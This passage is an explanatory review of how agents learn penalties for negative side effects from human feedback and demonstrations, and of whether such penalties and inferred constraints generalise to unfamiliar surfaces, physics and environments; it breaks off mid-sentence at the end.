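# Do learned side-effect penalties work on objects, states and environments they were not trained on?

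## How an agent learns a penalty for side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent, such as a robot or an autonomous program, causes in its surroundings and that is not part of its task. It is negative if the people concerned would object to it, as when a robot dirties the rug while pushing a box across a room. Designers cannot list every such effect before they deploy a system, so one line of research has the agent learn about them afterwards. People judge some of the agent's actions, a statistical model turns their judgements into a penalty, and the agent plans again with the penalty included. The penalty is a function that takes an action in a state and returns a cost.

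*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. When an objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent will accept major damage to the rest for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can write down a penalty for everything. One of the paper's suggestions is to learn the penalty over many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This approach depends on the penalty carrying over to situations it was not trained on.

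An agent can cause side effects even when its goal is well chosen. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give the example of a self-driving car that might speed through puddles to minimise travel time and soak pedestrians. They list three reasons why an agent lacks the relevant knowledge: side effects are hard to foresee, the place of use differs from the place of testing, and people differ in what they mind. They also describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only once people in Asia were using the machines.

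### What the agent's model contains

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands and whether it is pushing a box. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action (hence "Markov"). A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state, and a cost is a negative reward. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

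Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones and are missing from its model. A function N gives the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent follows a given sequence of states and actions in a given environment. A second function gives the penalty, which also depends on how much the user tolerates. The agent knows neither function at the start. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* instead defines a side effect as a change in the real world, good or bad, that an inaccurate model may fail to predict.

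The 2022 framework covers only harms that immediately follow an action, occur every time the agent takes that action in the same state, do not stop the agent from finishing its task, and are unpleasant rather than dangerous. These restrictions make the learning problem tractable because the penalty, written R_N(s, a), can be assigned to a single state-action pair.

The box-pushing robot is their main illustration. It has to push a box to a goal on a grid of 15 by 15 cells as quickly as possible, and every action takes one unit of time. A state has four parts: the two coordinates of the robot, a variable b for whether it is pushing the box, and a variable c for the surface type of the cell it is on. Pushing the box over surface 1 costs 10, over surface 2 it costs 5, and over anything else it costs nothing. The penalty model receives only b and c. (In a variant the authors take c away as well,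 which leaves the model blind to the cause of the harm.)

### From feedback to a penalty

In this framework, the agent collects feedback, fits a model that extends the feedback to state–action pairs nobody judged, and replans. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) presented a first version.

Forms of feedback differ a good deal in how much information they give the agent. Under *random queries*, the agent picks state–action pairs at random and the human states the exact penalty for each. This is ideal but not very realistic, since few people could say offhand that a dirty rug deserves a penalty of 10 rather than 8. Under *approval*, the human only accepts or rejects the action. An accepted action gets a penalty of 0 and a rejected one gets a fixed penalty k, which Saisubramanian and colleagues set to the largest penalty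 in the problem. A strict judge rejects every harmful action, so surfaces 1 and 2 both get a penalty of 10. A lenient judge rejects only severe harm, so surface 2 gets a penalty of 0.

With *corrections*, the human watches the robot carry out its plan, stops it at an unacceptable action and names a better one. The robot then marks every action in that state except the better one as unacceptable, even harmless ones, and treats any action the human doesn't stop as acceptable. With *demonstrations*, the human performs the whole task a few times, and the robot marks its planned action as harmful wherever it differs from the human's. If the person goes left around a table when going right would have been just as good, the robot learns that going right is bad. It learns nothing about states the person never visited. An agent can also learn without a human by trying out actions in a simulator that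 returns penalties, but somebody has to build those penalties into the simulator.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, add versions of approval and correction in which the human also names the severity of the harm, which restores the difference between 5 and 10. They also add rankings, in which the human picks the safer of two actions. If both are safe, the human picks at random, and the other action is still marked as unacceptable. Their agent starts with every action marked as harmless and updates these labels from feedback. They assume that any answer the human gives is immediate and accurate.

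For the second step, the 2022 paper uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by yes-or-no questions about their features ("is the robot pushing a box?") and predicts the average penalty of the examples in the same group. Anand and Saisubramanian instead have the forest predict a category (no harm, mild, severe) and convert the categories to 0, 5 and 10. Both papers note that another learning method could replace the forest. This is true for fitting the labels, but it is less clear that the choice of method wouldn't matter for predictions on examples very different from the labelled ones.

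Four answers are enough to follow the procedure through. Let surface 1 be a rug, surface 2 a doormat and surface 3 bare floor, and suppose that the human has answered these random queries:

| Cell | Pushing the box? (b) | Surface (c) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| column 3, row 5 | yes | 1, rug | 10 |
| column 8, row 2 | yes | 2, doormat | 5 |
| column 6, row 9 | yes | 3, bare floor | 0 |
| column 12, row 5 | no | 1, rug | 0 |

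The coordinates are not among the model's inputs, so the answer about one rug cell becomes the answer for every rug cell in the room. With two values of b and three of c there are only six combinations, and the four answers cover four of them. The other two are walking without the box over the doormat and over bare floor. A single decision tree grown until it fits all four rows returns 0 for both, which is right. This is generalisation in the modest sense that the framework needs: new cells and new rooms, made of surfaces and actions that the model has already met. (A real forest needs many more answers than four, and the authors allow up to 7,000 queries.)

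### Weighing the penalty against the task

The robot now has two things to minimise, time and penalty, and they conflict. Say it has three routes to the goal:

| Route | Moves | Penalty | Moves plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight on, over two rug cells | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| over one doormat cell | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| bare floor all the way | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Before any feedback the robot takes the first route, because it is the shortest.

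Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the two objectives in a *lexicographic order*: the task comes first, and the penalty only decides between routes that do equally well on it. Applied strictly, the penalty would have no effect here, because the three routes take different amounts of time. They therefore allow *slack*, δ, which is how much of the best possible task result the agent may give up to reduce the penalty. With a slack of 2, the robot may use up to 10 moves and goes over the doormat. With a slack of 6, it can keep to the bare floor. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, their algorithm solves the task once with every action available and once with the harmful ones disabled, then takes the difference, which here is 14 − 8 = 6. If disabling those actions leaves no route, the harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

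The device comes from Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, who found a strict order too rigid because it rules out even a very good trade. Their planner solves the first objective and then keeps, in each state s, only the actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

A₂(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ }

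Q₁(s, a) is the expected total task reward if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally for the task afterwards. The planner then minimises the penalty using only the actions in A₂(s). Each of these actions loses at most (1 − γ)δ, so the discounted losses add up to at most δ, which proves the guarantee. The rule is cautious, because with γ = 0.95 and a slack of 6, each move may lose only 0.3, which is less than one sideways step loses on the grid. Wray and colleagues present the rule as a worst-case bound that can be relaxed in practice, so the route arithmetic above treats slack as a limit on the total loss over the whole trip.

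The alternative is a *weighted sum*, which Anand and Saisubramanian use. The agent optimises θ₁ × task reward + θ₂ × penalty term, and in their experiments both weights are 1. In the table, equal weights favour the bare floor, with a total of 14 against 15 for the doormat and 28 for the rug. If the penalty counts for half as much, the doormat wins with 12.5, against 14 for the floor and 18 for the rug. At a tenth, the rug wins. The result therefore depends on how many extra minutes someone decides it is worth spending to avoid a dirty rug. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider having to tune such weights a drawback and prefer an ordering. In their version the ordering can change with the context, so a car can rank speed first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in town.

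The two methods can also disagree whatever weight is put on the penalty. Suppose the middle route crosses three doormat cells instead of one, for a penalty of 15. It now beats the route over the rug only if the weight is above 0.4, and the bare-floor route only if the weight is below about 0.27. No weight meets both conditions, yet a slack of 2 selects this route. Wray and colleagues use a four-state example to prove that the best policy under a lexicographic order may be one that no weighted sum can produce. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) examines the preferences themselves and identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent a strict priority.

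The choice between the methods matters in practice when the penalty may be wrong. Suppose the model assigns a penalty of 10 to a harmless surface. Under a lexicographic order, the robot gives up at most the slack δ to avoid it, but under a weighted sum the detour can be as long as the mistaken penalty justifies. Slack doesn't help if the model instead predicts a penalty of 0 for a surface that the box will ruin, since the robot then goes straight over it under either method. The order of priorities also assumes that the harm is tolerable, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the order may have to change when side effects threaten safety.

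Now someone lays a fourth surface across the bare-floor route, perhaps a sheet of drawings left out to dry. The robot's sensors register it as c = 4, and no human has answered a query about it, but the model still returns a penalty. If c enters the decision tree as an ordinary number, the tree has learned to split between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, so it groups 4 with bare floor and returns 0. If the designer had numbered the drawings 0 instead, the same tree would have grouped them with the rug and returned 10. Neither penalty depends on what a heavy box does to wet ink. This leaves open what the penalty should be for a surface nobody labelled, and whether any amount of feedback about the other three could have determined it.

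## Kinds of novelty, and what training data cannot settle

The sheet of drawings is only one way a situation can be new to the robot. The robot may also encounter a familiar rug in another room, or a rug that slides under the box when earlier rugs stayed put. More feedback of the kind the robot already has will resolve some of these cases but won't help with others.

### Five kinds of novelty

The mildest case is *a familiar surface in a new place*, such as a rug in a bedroom the robot has never entered. The penalty model doesn't receive the location, so it still returns 10, which is right as long as the correct penalty doesn't depend on the room.

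*A new combination of familiar features* is harder. Suppose people have labelled pushing the box over the rug (10), pushing it over bare floor (0) and walking over the doormat without the box (0), but not pushing the box over the doormat. A model that adds a penalty for pushing to a penalty for the surface, with bare floor at 0, returns 0. The right answer is 5, because the harm comes from the box and the doormat together. One more query fixes this, and with six combinations the robot can ask about all of them. With twenty yes-or-no features there are over a million combinations, so the model has to rely on the assumption that most features don't interact. Where that assumption holds, predicting the penalty for a new combination is ordinary interpolation.

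The drawings are an example of *a new object or feature value*. Another thousand labels for rugs, doormats and bare floor would not teach the robot anything about wet ink.

Sometimes *the same action has new consequences*. In another building the rug lies on polished stone, and a push makes it slide and bring down a lamp. The model's inputs haven't changed, so it still returns 10. Amodei and colleagues give a similar example: a robot that has found harsh cleaning materials useful on factory floors could do a lot of harm with them in an office. The old labels were correct for the building where people gave them, but collecting more there would only reinforce an answer that doesn't apply in the new one.

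The harm may also depend on *a feature the model lacks*. If the model receives b but not c, every push looks the same to it. With equal numbers of labels for the three surfaces, a least-squares fit gives every push a penalty of 5, too low for the rug and too high for the floor. More labels make that average more precise without making it more useful. (A later section deals with side effects the agent cannot perceive.)

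The same situation can involve different kinds of novelty for different models. If the designer adds an input for whether the rug can slide, the building with stone floors becomes a case of a new feature value.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound that separates several of these problems. For a model trained in setting 1 and used in setting 0, with high probability:

error in use ≤ best achievable error + 2C√(V/n) + 2·E|f₁ − f₀| + 2·d(P₁, P₀)

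Here n is the number of labels, V measures how flexible the family of models is, and C is a constant. E|f₁ − f₀| is the average difference between the labelling rules in the two settings, and the sliding rug is an example of such a difference. The last term uses the total variation distance d, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two settings give to any set of inputs. If none of the cells the robot crossed in training held drawings, but a tenth of those it crosses in use do, d is at least 0.1, and the bound allows an extra error of 0.2. A missing feature raises the best achievable error. Only the term 2C√(V/n) shrinks as people supply more labels.

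The bound applies equally to an unlabelled combination and to the drawings, because neither occurred in training. The combination is easier than the drawings only if the designer can assume something about the form of the penalty.

### A weight that no label touches

The drawings show most plainly why extra labels don't help. Consider only moves that push the box, and describe each by a list φ of four numbers, one for each surface. The number for the surface under the box is 1 and the others are 0. The predicted penalty is

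w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where the weights w are what the model learns. The labelled examples are:

| Surface | φ | Penalty from the human |
|---|---|---|
| rug | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| doormat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| bare floor | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| drawings | (0, 0, 0, 1) | none |

The three answers fix w₁ = 10, w₂ = 5 and w₃ = 0. But w₄ is multiplied by zero in each of them, so the weights (10, 5, 0, 0), (10, 5, 0, 10) and (10, 5, 0, 1000) all fit the labels perfectly. All three would still fit if the human answered 7,000 queries about the three old surfaces.

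If a list of numbers v satisfies v·φ = 0 for every training example, then the weights w + v and w give the same predictions on all of them. This also applies to features that always occur together. If every rug in training was red, the labels determine that the weights for "rug" and "red" add up to 10, but not how the 10 is divided between them.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If an input is zero in every training example, and the prior (the distribution over weights before any data) treats a first-layer weight on that input as independent of the other weights, then training does not change the distribution over that weight.

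*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar gap in a small grid world. A designer writes a reward function for a robot she expects to cross dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour during training. The paper's method has the robot treat this weight as unknown (discussed in a later section), whereas most learning methods settle on a single value.

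### What the learner puts in the gap

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

where yᵢ is the penalty the human gave and λ is a small positive number that discourages large weights. The first sum doesn't depend on w₄ at all. That leaves λw₄², which is smallest at w₄ = 0. After n labels for the rug, its weight is 10n/(n + λ), which approaches 10 as labels accumulate. The weight for the drawings is exactly 0 throughout, and so is the penalty.

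A minor change to the set-up, fitting a constant as well as the weights, changes the answer. Many implementations add this constant to every prediction and leave it out of the λ term. With one label per surface, the constant is 5, the average of 10, 5 and 0, and the weights measure departures from it. The drawings still have a weight of 0, but their predicted penalty is now 5.

A decision tree never splits on φ₄, because all the labelled examples have the same value of φ₄ and one branch would be empty. The penalty for the drawings therefore depends on the other splits. If the tree splits first on whether the surface is the rug and then on whether it is the doormat, the drawings are grouped with bare floor and get a penalty of 0. If it splits first on whether the surface is bare floor, the drawings fall in the other branch and get a penalty of 5 or 10, depending on the next split. With one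 label per surface, these two first splits are equally good under the usual squared-error criterion, so the order of the columns in the data file may determine which is used, and therefore whether the robot drives over the drawings.

A *Gaussian process* starts from a default penalty, called the prior mean, and adjusts it using the labelled cases that most resemble the new one. The prior mean is 0 unless someone sets it to something else. If the drawings are unlike all three surfaces by the designer's measure of resemblance, the labels have no effect and the predicted penalty is the prior mean.

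These methods had a separate entry for the drawings, but often the model has only sensor readings. Suppose it receives the brightness of the surface, x, which is 0.2 for the rug, 0.4 for the doormat and 0.6 for the floor. The line 15 − 25x fits all three labels exactly. White paper has a brightness of 0.9, which gives a penalty of −7.5, so the robot would earn a bonus for dragging the box across the drawings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included this problem in their harder experiments, where each terrain produces 50 sensor values. A linear fit to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells gave lava an arbitrary value. In another version, a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, and there was a fair chance that it would classify at least one lava cell as a target.

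Large neural networks may behave more regularly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's built-in constants dominate the output. They found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

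With squared error, the best single guess is the average label. If 90 out of 100 labels are 0, five are 5 and five are 10, the average is 0.75. A penalty network that followed the pattern would therefore treat almost anything unfamiliar as nearly harmless, only because most of the cells people judged were harmless. Kang and colleagues didn't test penalties for side effects, so this is an extrapolation from their result.

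Learning from demonstrations can produce the opposite default. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer what an expert was forbidden to do from the rewarding actions the expert passed up. More than one set of constraints fits the demonstrations, and they report that the method typically forbids everything the expert did not do. A robot trained this way would avoid the drawings, along with any harmless surface the expert never had reason to cross.

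Still, no penalty is the most common result, because zero is the usual starting point for weights and prior means, as it is for the labels of Anand and Saisubramanian's agent. People add the λ term to stop a model from fitting noise, and they leave the prior mean at 0 for convenience. Neither is a decision that new objects are safe to damage. (Designers can choose a default on purpose, as a later section explains.)

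Ignoring an unfamiliar feature can also be right. In the standard set of handwritten digits that Izmailov and colleagues used, the corner pixels are always black, so the training data do not determine the weights on those pixels. An ordinary network sets these weights near zero, so bright corners in a new image hardly affect it. When they added fog or extra brightness to the images, a combination of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy, while one of their Bayesian networks, which draws the undetermined weights at random from the prior, did no better than guessing. Corner brightness is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, but ink on the floor may matter a lot to whether harm was done. Both features are always zero in training, so the training data cannot show which one is safe to ignore.

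### The hope that side effects resemble one another

Amodei and colleagues were more optimistic about transfer. In 2016 they suggested learning the penalty over many tasks, because side effects may be more alike than the tasks themselves, even when one of the robots controls a factory. They proposed training the side-effect and task parts of the system with separate parameters, so that engineers can keep one and replace the other. A penalty certified as safe in one task might then be easier to certify in the next. They wanted to eventually test whether the penalty transfers to "totally new applications".

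Several later papers build on the same separation. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits the reward into a part that belongs to the human and stays the same in every task, and a part specific to each task. The agent tries to surprise the human with suboptimal behaviour in as few tasks as possible. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a safety agent alongside the one that does the task, then reuses the safety agent without retraining to test whether the notion of a side effect carries over. Kim and colleagues use demonstrations from several tasks to narrow down their overcautious constraints. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

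The transfer works only if the model's features represent old and new harms similarly. Suppose the robot rates how badly a dragged box soils each surface, with 2 for the rug, 1 for the doormat and 0 for bare floor. A weight of 5 on this rating fits the three labels. If the drawings rate 2, the robot assigns them a penalty of 10 by ordinary interpolation. The argument about w₄ no longer applies because the model has no separate weight for drawings.

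The rating must also have varied in training, or its weight would be undetermined, and the robot has to rate the new object correctly. If a second trained model supplies the rating, the same question about novelty applies to that model. Finally, the rating has to measure what makes the effect harmful. Brightness also fitted all three labels perfectly but gave the drawings −7.5 instead of 10, and a designer can't use those labels to choose between the two. The designer therefore either assumes the resemblance when choosing the features or establishes it with labels from elsewhere.

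*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) makes this dependence explicit. Its method finds regions of states that are guaranteed to be safe or unsafe, given the data and provided the constraint has the chosen mathematical form. An earlier paper, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), recovers a guaranteed underapproximation of a constraint shared across tasks, such as an accident scene that a car must avoid wherever it is going. Applied to the box, the same reasoning puts the drawings in neither group if each surface has a separate weight, in the unsafe group if the penalty uses the soiling rating, and in the safe group if it uses brightness.

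### What the theory of distribution shift requires

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what a learner must assume if it has labelled examples from one setting and only unlabelled ones from another. They consider the following assumptions:

- The inputs in the two settings are similarly distributed, as measured on the regions where two candidate predictors could disagree.
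- Some single predictor in the learner's family does well in both settings.
- The same input has the same label in both settings, the *covariate shift* assumption.

For learning to succeed in a new environment, it is enough that the inputs resemble the training inputs and that a single predictor works well in both settings. Ben-David and colleagues prove that assuming an unchanged labelling rule cannot replace either condition. For side effects, the unchanged rule is the most natural of the three assumptions (a ruined rug is a ruined rug everywhere), but it contributes least to successful learning.

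Their proof constructs two possible worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a robot has the same labels for rugs, doormats and floors in both worlds, and the same unlabelled photographs of a house full of drawings, but the drawings are precious in one world and scrap paper in the other. Both worlds fit the labels, and the labelling rule for the old surfaces never changes. Whatever the sample size or algorithm, the robot's error rates on the drawings in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong about them at least half the time in one of the worlds.

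A learner can also fail when the new inputs closely resemble the training inputs. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with points placed along a line at multiples of a small number. The training points are the odd multiples, all labelled 0, and the test points are the even multiples, all labelled 1. The two sets interleave so closely that they count as nearly the same distribution. The covariate shift assumption, that the labelling rule stays the same, technically holds because no point belongs to both sets. Yet the best simple threshold for the training points is wrong on almost every test point. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption "very strong" and "also untestable", and consider its untestability a particular problem for safety because the system can fail silently. Testing the assumption requires labels from the new setting, which the learner lacks.

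A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that are typical of the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that a learner can't distinguish using its data. Reweighting lowers the error from 1 to nearly 0 in one and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other. The remedy isn't available for the drawings, since there are no labelled drawings to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such missing coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

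These worst-case theorems about yes-or-no labels show that no learner can succeed on some pairs of settings, but not how often real homes and offices are like that. Furniture may well be similar enough across buildings for the 2016 hope to come true in many of them, but that has to be measured.

Under suitable assumptions, unlabelled observations of the new setting can reduce the number of labels needed. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, describes cases in which the labelled sample can stay at its usual size if the learner has enough unlabelled examples from the new setting. Even under very strong assumptions, however, the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

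The impossibility results hold only while the learner has no labels from the new setting. If a human answers one query about the drawings, that answer determines w₄. One answer helps much less with the sliding rug if the model can't distinguish the two buildings. Suppose it has ten old rug labels of 10 and gets a new one of 40 because of the lamp. A least-squares fit averages the eleven labels and predicts about 12.7, which is too high for the first building and far too low for the second.

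## What reported experiments have tested and what they have left out

A learned penalty can do well in an experiment because it generalises, or because the test contained little that was new. Most tests of side-effect penalties move familiar surfaces and obstacles to new places. Researchers who infer constraints from demonstrations have gone further and changed the layout, the physics or the reward for the task. Tests with a kind of harm that was missing from the training data are rare. (The lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid world is one.)

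### Penalties learned from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their box-pushing robot on five versions of the 15-by-15 grid, each with a different starting point for the box and different patches of harmful floor. They also simulated a car on five maps of the same size, which differed in the start, the goal and the positions of puddles and pedestrians. The car loses 2 points for each move at low speed and 1 at high speed, but at high speed it splashes through puddles, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians are near. The inputs to its penalty model are the speed and whether there is a puddle or a pedestrian. The results are averages over 100 trials, and the comparison included an agent that asked nothing and an oracle that knew the true penalties.

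Random queries and strict approval sharply reduced the harm within 500 queries, and corrections did so with fewer. With lenient approval, the agent did not learn about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always reduce the harm further. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this to too few examples of harm and to states the demonstrator never visited. The demonstrator also sometimes chose actions that exceeded the robot's slack.

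The box example shows how demonstrations can mislead. A person who wants a clean rug steers around it, so the demonstrations contain no rug cells. The robot's plan first differs from the person's at the cell before the rug. That cell is bare floor, and the robot records a harmful action there. A model that receives only b and c then has some evidence against pushing the box over bare floor but none against pushing it over the rug.

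Another experiment removed every harmless route and allowed a slack of 15% of the expected task cost. Strict approval now did worse because it assigns the same penalty to the rug and the doormat, so the robot can't pick the lesser harm.

The good results at 500 queries are weak evidence about how well the penalties work on new kinds of harm. The box-pushing model can distinguish six combinations of inputs, and the car's model at most eight. If a combination accounts for 1% of all state–action pairs, the chance that 500 random queries miss it is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. After 500 queries, people have therefore labelled practically every combination the model can distinguish, and the test maps only rearrange known types of surface.

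Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose where to ask and in which format. It groups states with similar features into clusters and asks about at least one state from each cluster in every round, with more questions where the previous answers contradicted its model. They tried this on four simulated tasks:

- A robot crosses a city, where driving over grass is a mild harm and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one.
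- A robot hurries past vases. Breaking one on carpet is mild, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- A robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can prevent the harm by wrapping the box first.
- In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and being hit is a severe harm.

Their method did about as well as the alternatives or better on all four. The alternatives included always using the lowest-cost format and picking the states at random. In the city, the average cost was 36 for a robot that had learned nothing, 49 for a robot using their method and 51 for the oracle, which had full knowledge. Avoiding the grass therefore raised the average cost of the trip by about a third.

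The order of the formats also mattered. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task but after them in the vase task.

These tests again involve little novelty. The city has only three possible combinations of features (concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle), the vase task has three and the box task about four. With three clusters, one round of questions can cover every combination the robot will meet in the city. With two clusters, two of the combinations have to share one, and a round can miss one of them. Performance generally improved when Anand and Saisubramanian went from two clusters to three, so the missed combinations probably lowered it. A program answered the questions in these three tasks. Freeway is more complicated, because the model receives the coordinates of the cars and the feedback comes from recordings of people's play and eye movements.

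Some harms depend on a whole sequence of actions, since a passenger may tolerate one splash but not ten. Srivastava (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, predicted such harms with a *finite-state controller*, a small machine that reads a list of true-or-false facts at each step, moves between a few internal nodes and outputs a severity at the end of the trip. The nodes are its only memory. In the box task, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug is mild and dirtying more is severe. In the driving task, the harm is mild if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route, and severe if pedestrians are near.

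Srivastava trained the controller for the box task on 75 labelled trips and tested it on 305 new ones. The driving controller had 300 training trips and 1,155 test trips. Controllers with four nodes classified 67% of the test trips correctly in both tasks, and those with eight nodes classified 91% correctly for the box and 93% for driving. These figures somewhat overstate the controllers' accuracy, because Srivastava trained each controller ten times and kept the run that did best on the test trips. In some simple box-pushing cases where single actions cause the harm, a planner that used the controller caused no harm, while the lexicographic planner caused some because of how it spreads its slack over the moves.

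The test trips combined familiar events in new sequences. Much longer trips would be a harder test, because a controller with a fixed number of nodes can't track an exact proportion over trips of every length. One that has learned to recognise a quarter of a 30-step trip may be wrong about a 300-step trip.

### Constraints carried to new environments

Researchers who infer prohibitions from demonstrations have paid more attention to transfer. Like Kim and colleagues, they start from the rewards that an expert passed up. Their method, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, usually assumes that the task's reward is known. In the version that Liu, Xu and colleagues describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent plans the best route it can find. It marks as forbidden any region on that route that the expert never entered, then plans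 again until its route matches the expert's. Scobee and Sastry presented a version for small discrete worlds in 2020. Malik, Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but only for hard constraints, which allow no violations.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for some years, most researchers applied inferred constraints only in the environment where they had learned them. One exception is *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), which describes an agent that learned to keep its distance from a wall and then followed a new wall without collisions. Another is *ILCL* (2025), which compares methods on three tasks, using 18 newly generated environments in total.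 Every method received the features that the true constraint depends on, so the comparison did not test whether the methods could choose those features themselves.

Yue and colleagues asked whether the agent needs an explicit constraint, or could instead learn a correction to the reward that makes the expert's choice the best one. Suppose one route earns 2 but crosses a dangerous cell, a safe route earns 1, and the expert takes the safe route. A correction of −1.5 for the dangerous cell explains this choice, because it reduces the first route's reward to 0.5. In a second environment, the dangerous route earns 2.5 and the safe route earns 0.5. The same correction reduces the dangerous route's reward to 1, which is still higher than 0.5, so the agent goes through the dangerous cell. An agent that had learned never to enter the cell would still avoid it.

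The correction fails because the expert's choice shows only that the danger outweighed one unit of reward, and the true penalty could be far larger. A person who answers a random query with "10" gives the size of the penalty directly, so penalties learned that way don't have this weakness. Approval and corrections without severities fall in between, because the designer has to pick the penalty k.

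For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that the inferred constraint keeps the agent from taking any action that breaks the rules in both environments, provided that in each of them the action would have earned more than the expert's own choice. This condition is needed because the expert's behavior reveals a prohibition only when the expert passes up a more rewarding action. The guarantee doesn't extend to harms that exist only in the new environment, such as dragging a box over wet drawings. By their bounds, learning the constraint takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as learning the correction, or 400 times as many when the discount factor γ is 0.95. For soft constraints, which tolerate a limited expected cost, the guarantee fails, although they argue that an inferred cost still works better than a correction when rewards change.

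Their main experiments used four small grid worlds. Between training and test, the probability that the agent moves at random rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. In the new environments, agents with corrected rewards entered forbidden cells, while agents with inferred constraints learned to stay out of them. This is good evidence about larger rewards, but the change in random movement was small.

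*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that larger changes in physics can make an inferred constraint misleading. An expert driver avoids hitting a wall and also avoids any state that makes a crash inevitable, such as approaching the wall at full speed from two metres away. The inferred constraint covers all these states (the "tube" of the title), which depend on the brakes. A robot with worse brakes could obey the constraint and still crash, and one with better brakes would keep further away than it needs to. The paper proposes learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the physics, such as contact with the wall. The sliding rug poses the same difficulty for a penalty, because people mind the broken lamp but their answers were about pushing a box over a rug.

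Inferred rewards can also transfer if the demonstrations are varied enough, as earlier researchers had shown for experts observed under sufficiently different physics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the conditions in which it most needs a demonstration. They prove guarantees for transfer to any new dynamics and report that the learner needs significantly fewer demonstrations.

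A learned reward also did better than a constraint method in a maze with traps. In *TW-CRL* (2025), the goal was in a single cell during the demonstrations, but the agents later had to find it anywhere in the maze. The average return was 221 with the learned reward and 90 with the constraint method. The return combines reaching the goal with avoiding traps, so these averages don't show how often either agent got caught in a trap.

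The theory favours learning constraints over learning rewards where safety has to be guaranteed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that inferred constraints can guarantee safety even when the experts' rewards are unknown, and that inferred rewards can't. Kim and colleagues give conditions under which a constraint learned from several tasks is safe on unseen ones, but they don't account for errors from having a limited number of demonstrations. Copying the expert's behaviour without inferring anything is the weakest option. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the standard way of copying produces a policy that acts at random in states the expert never visited and may violate restrictions that apply only in the new environment.

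The case for constraints over rewards is therefore strongest when a prohibition is absolute, still applies in the new environment and competes with a task reward that has changed. The experiments compare as follows:

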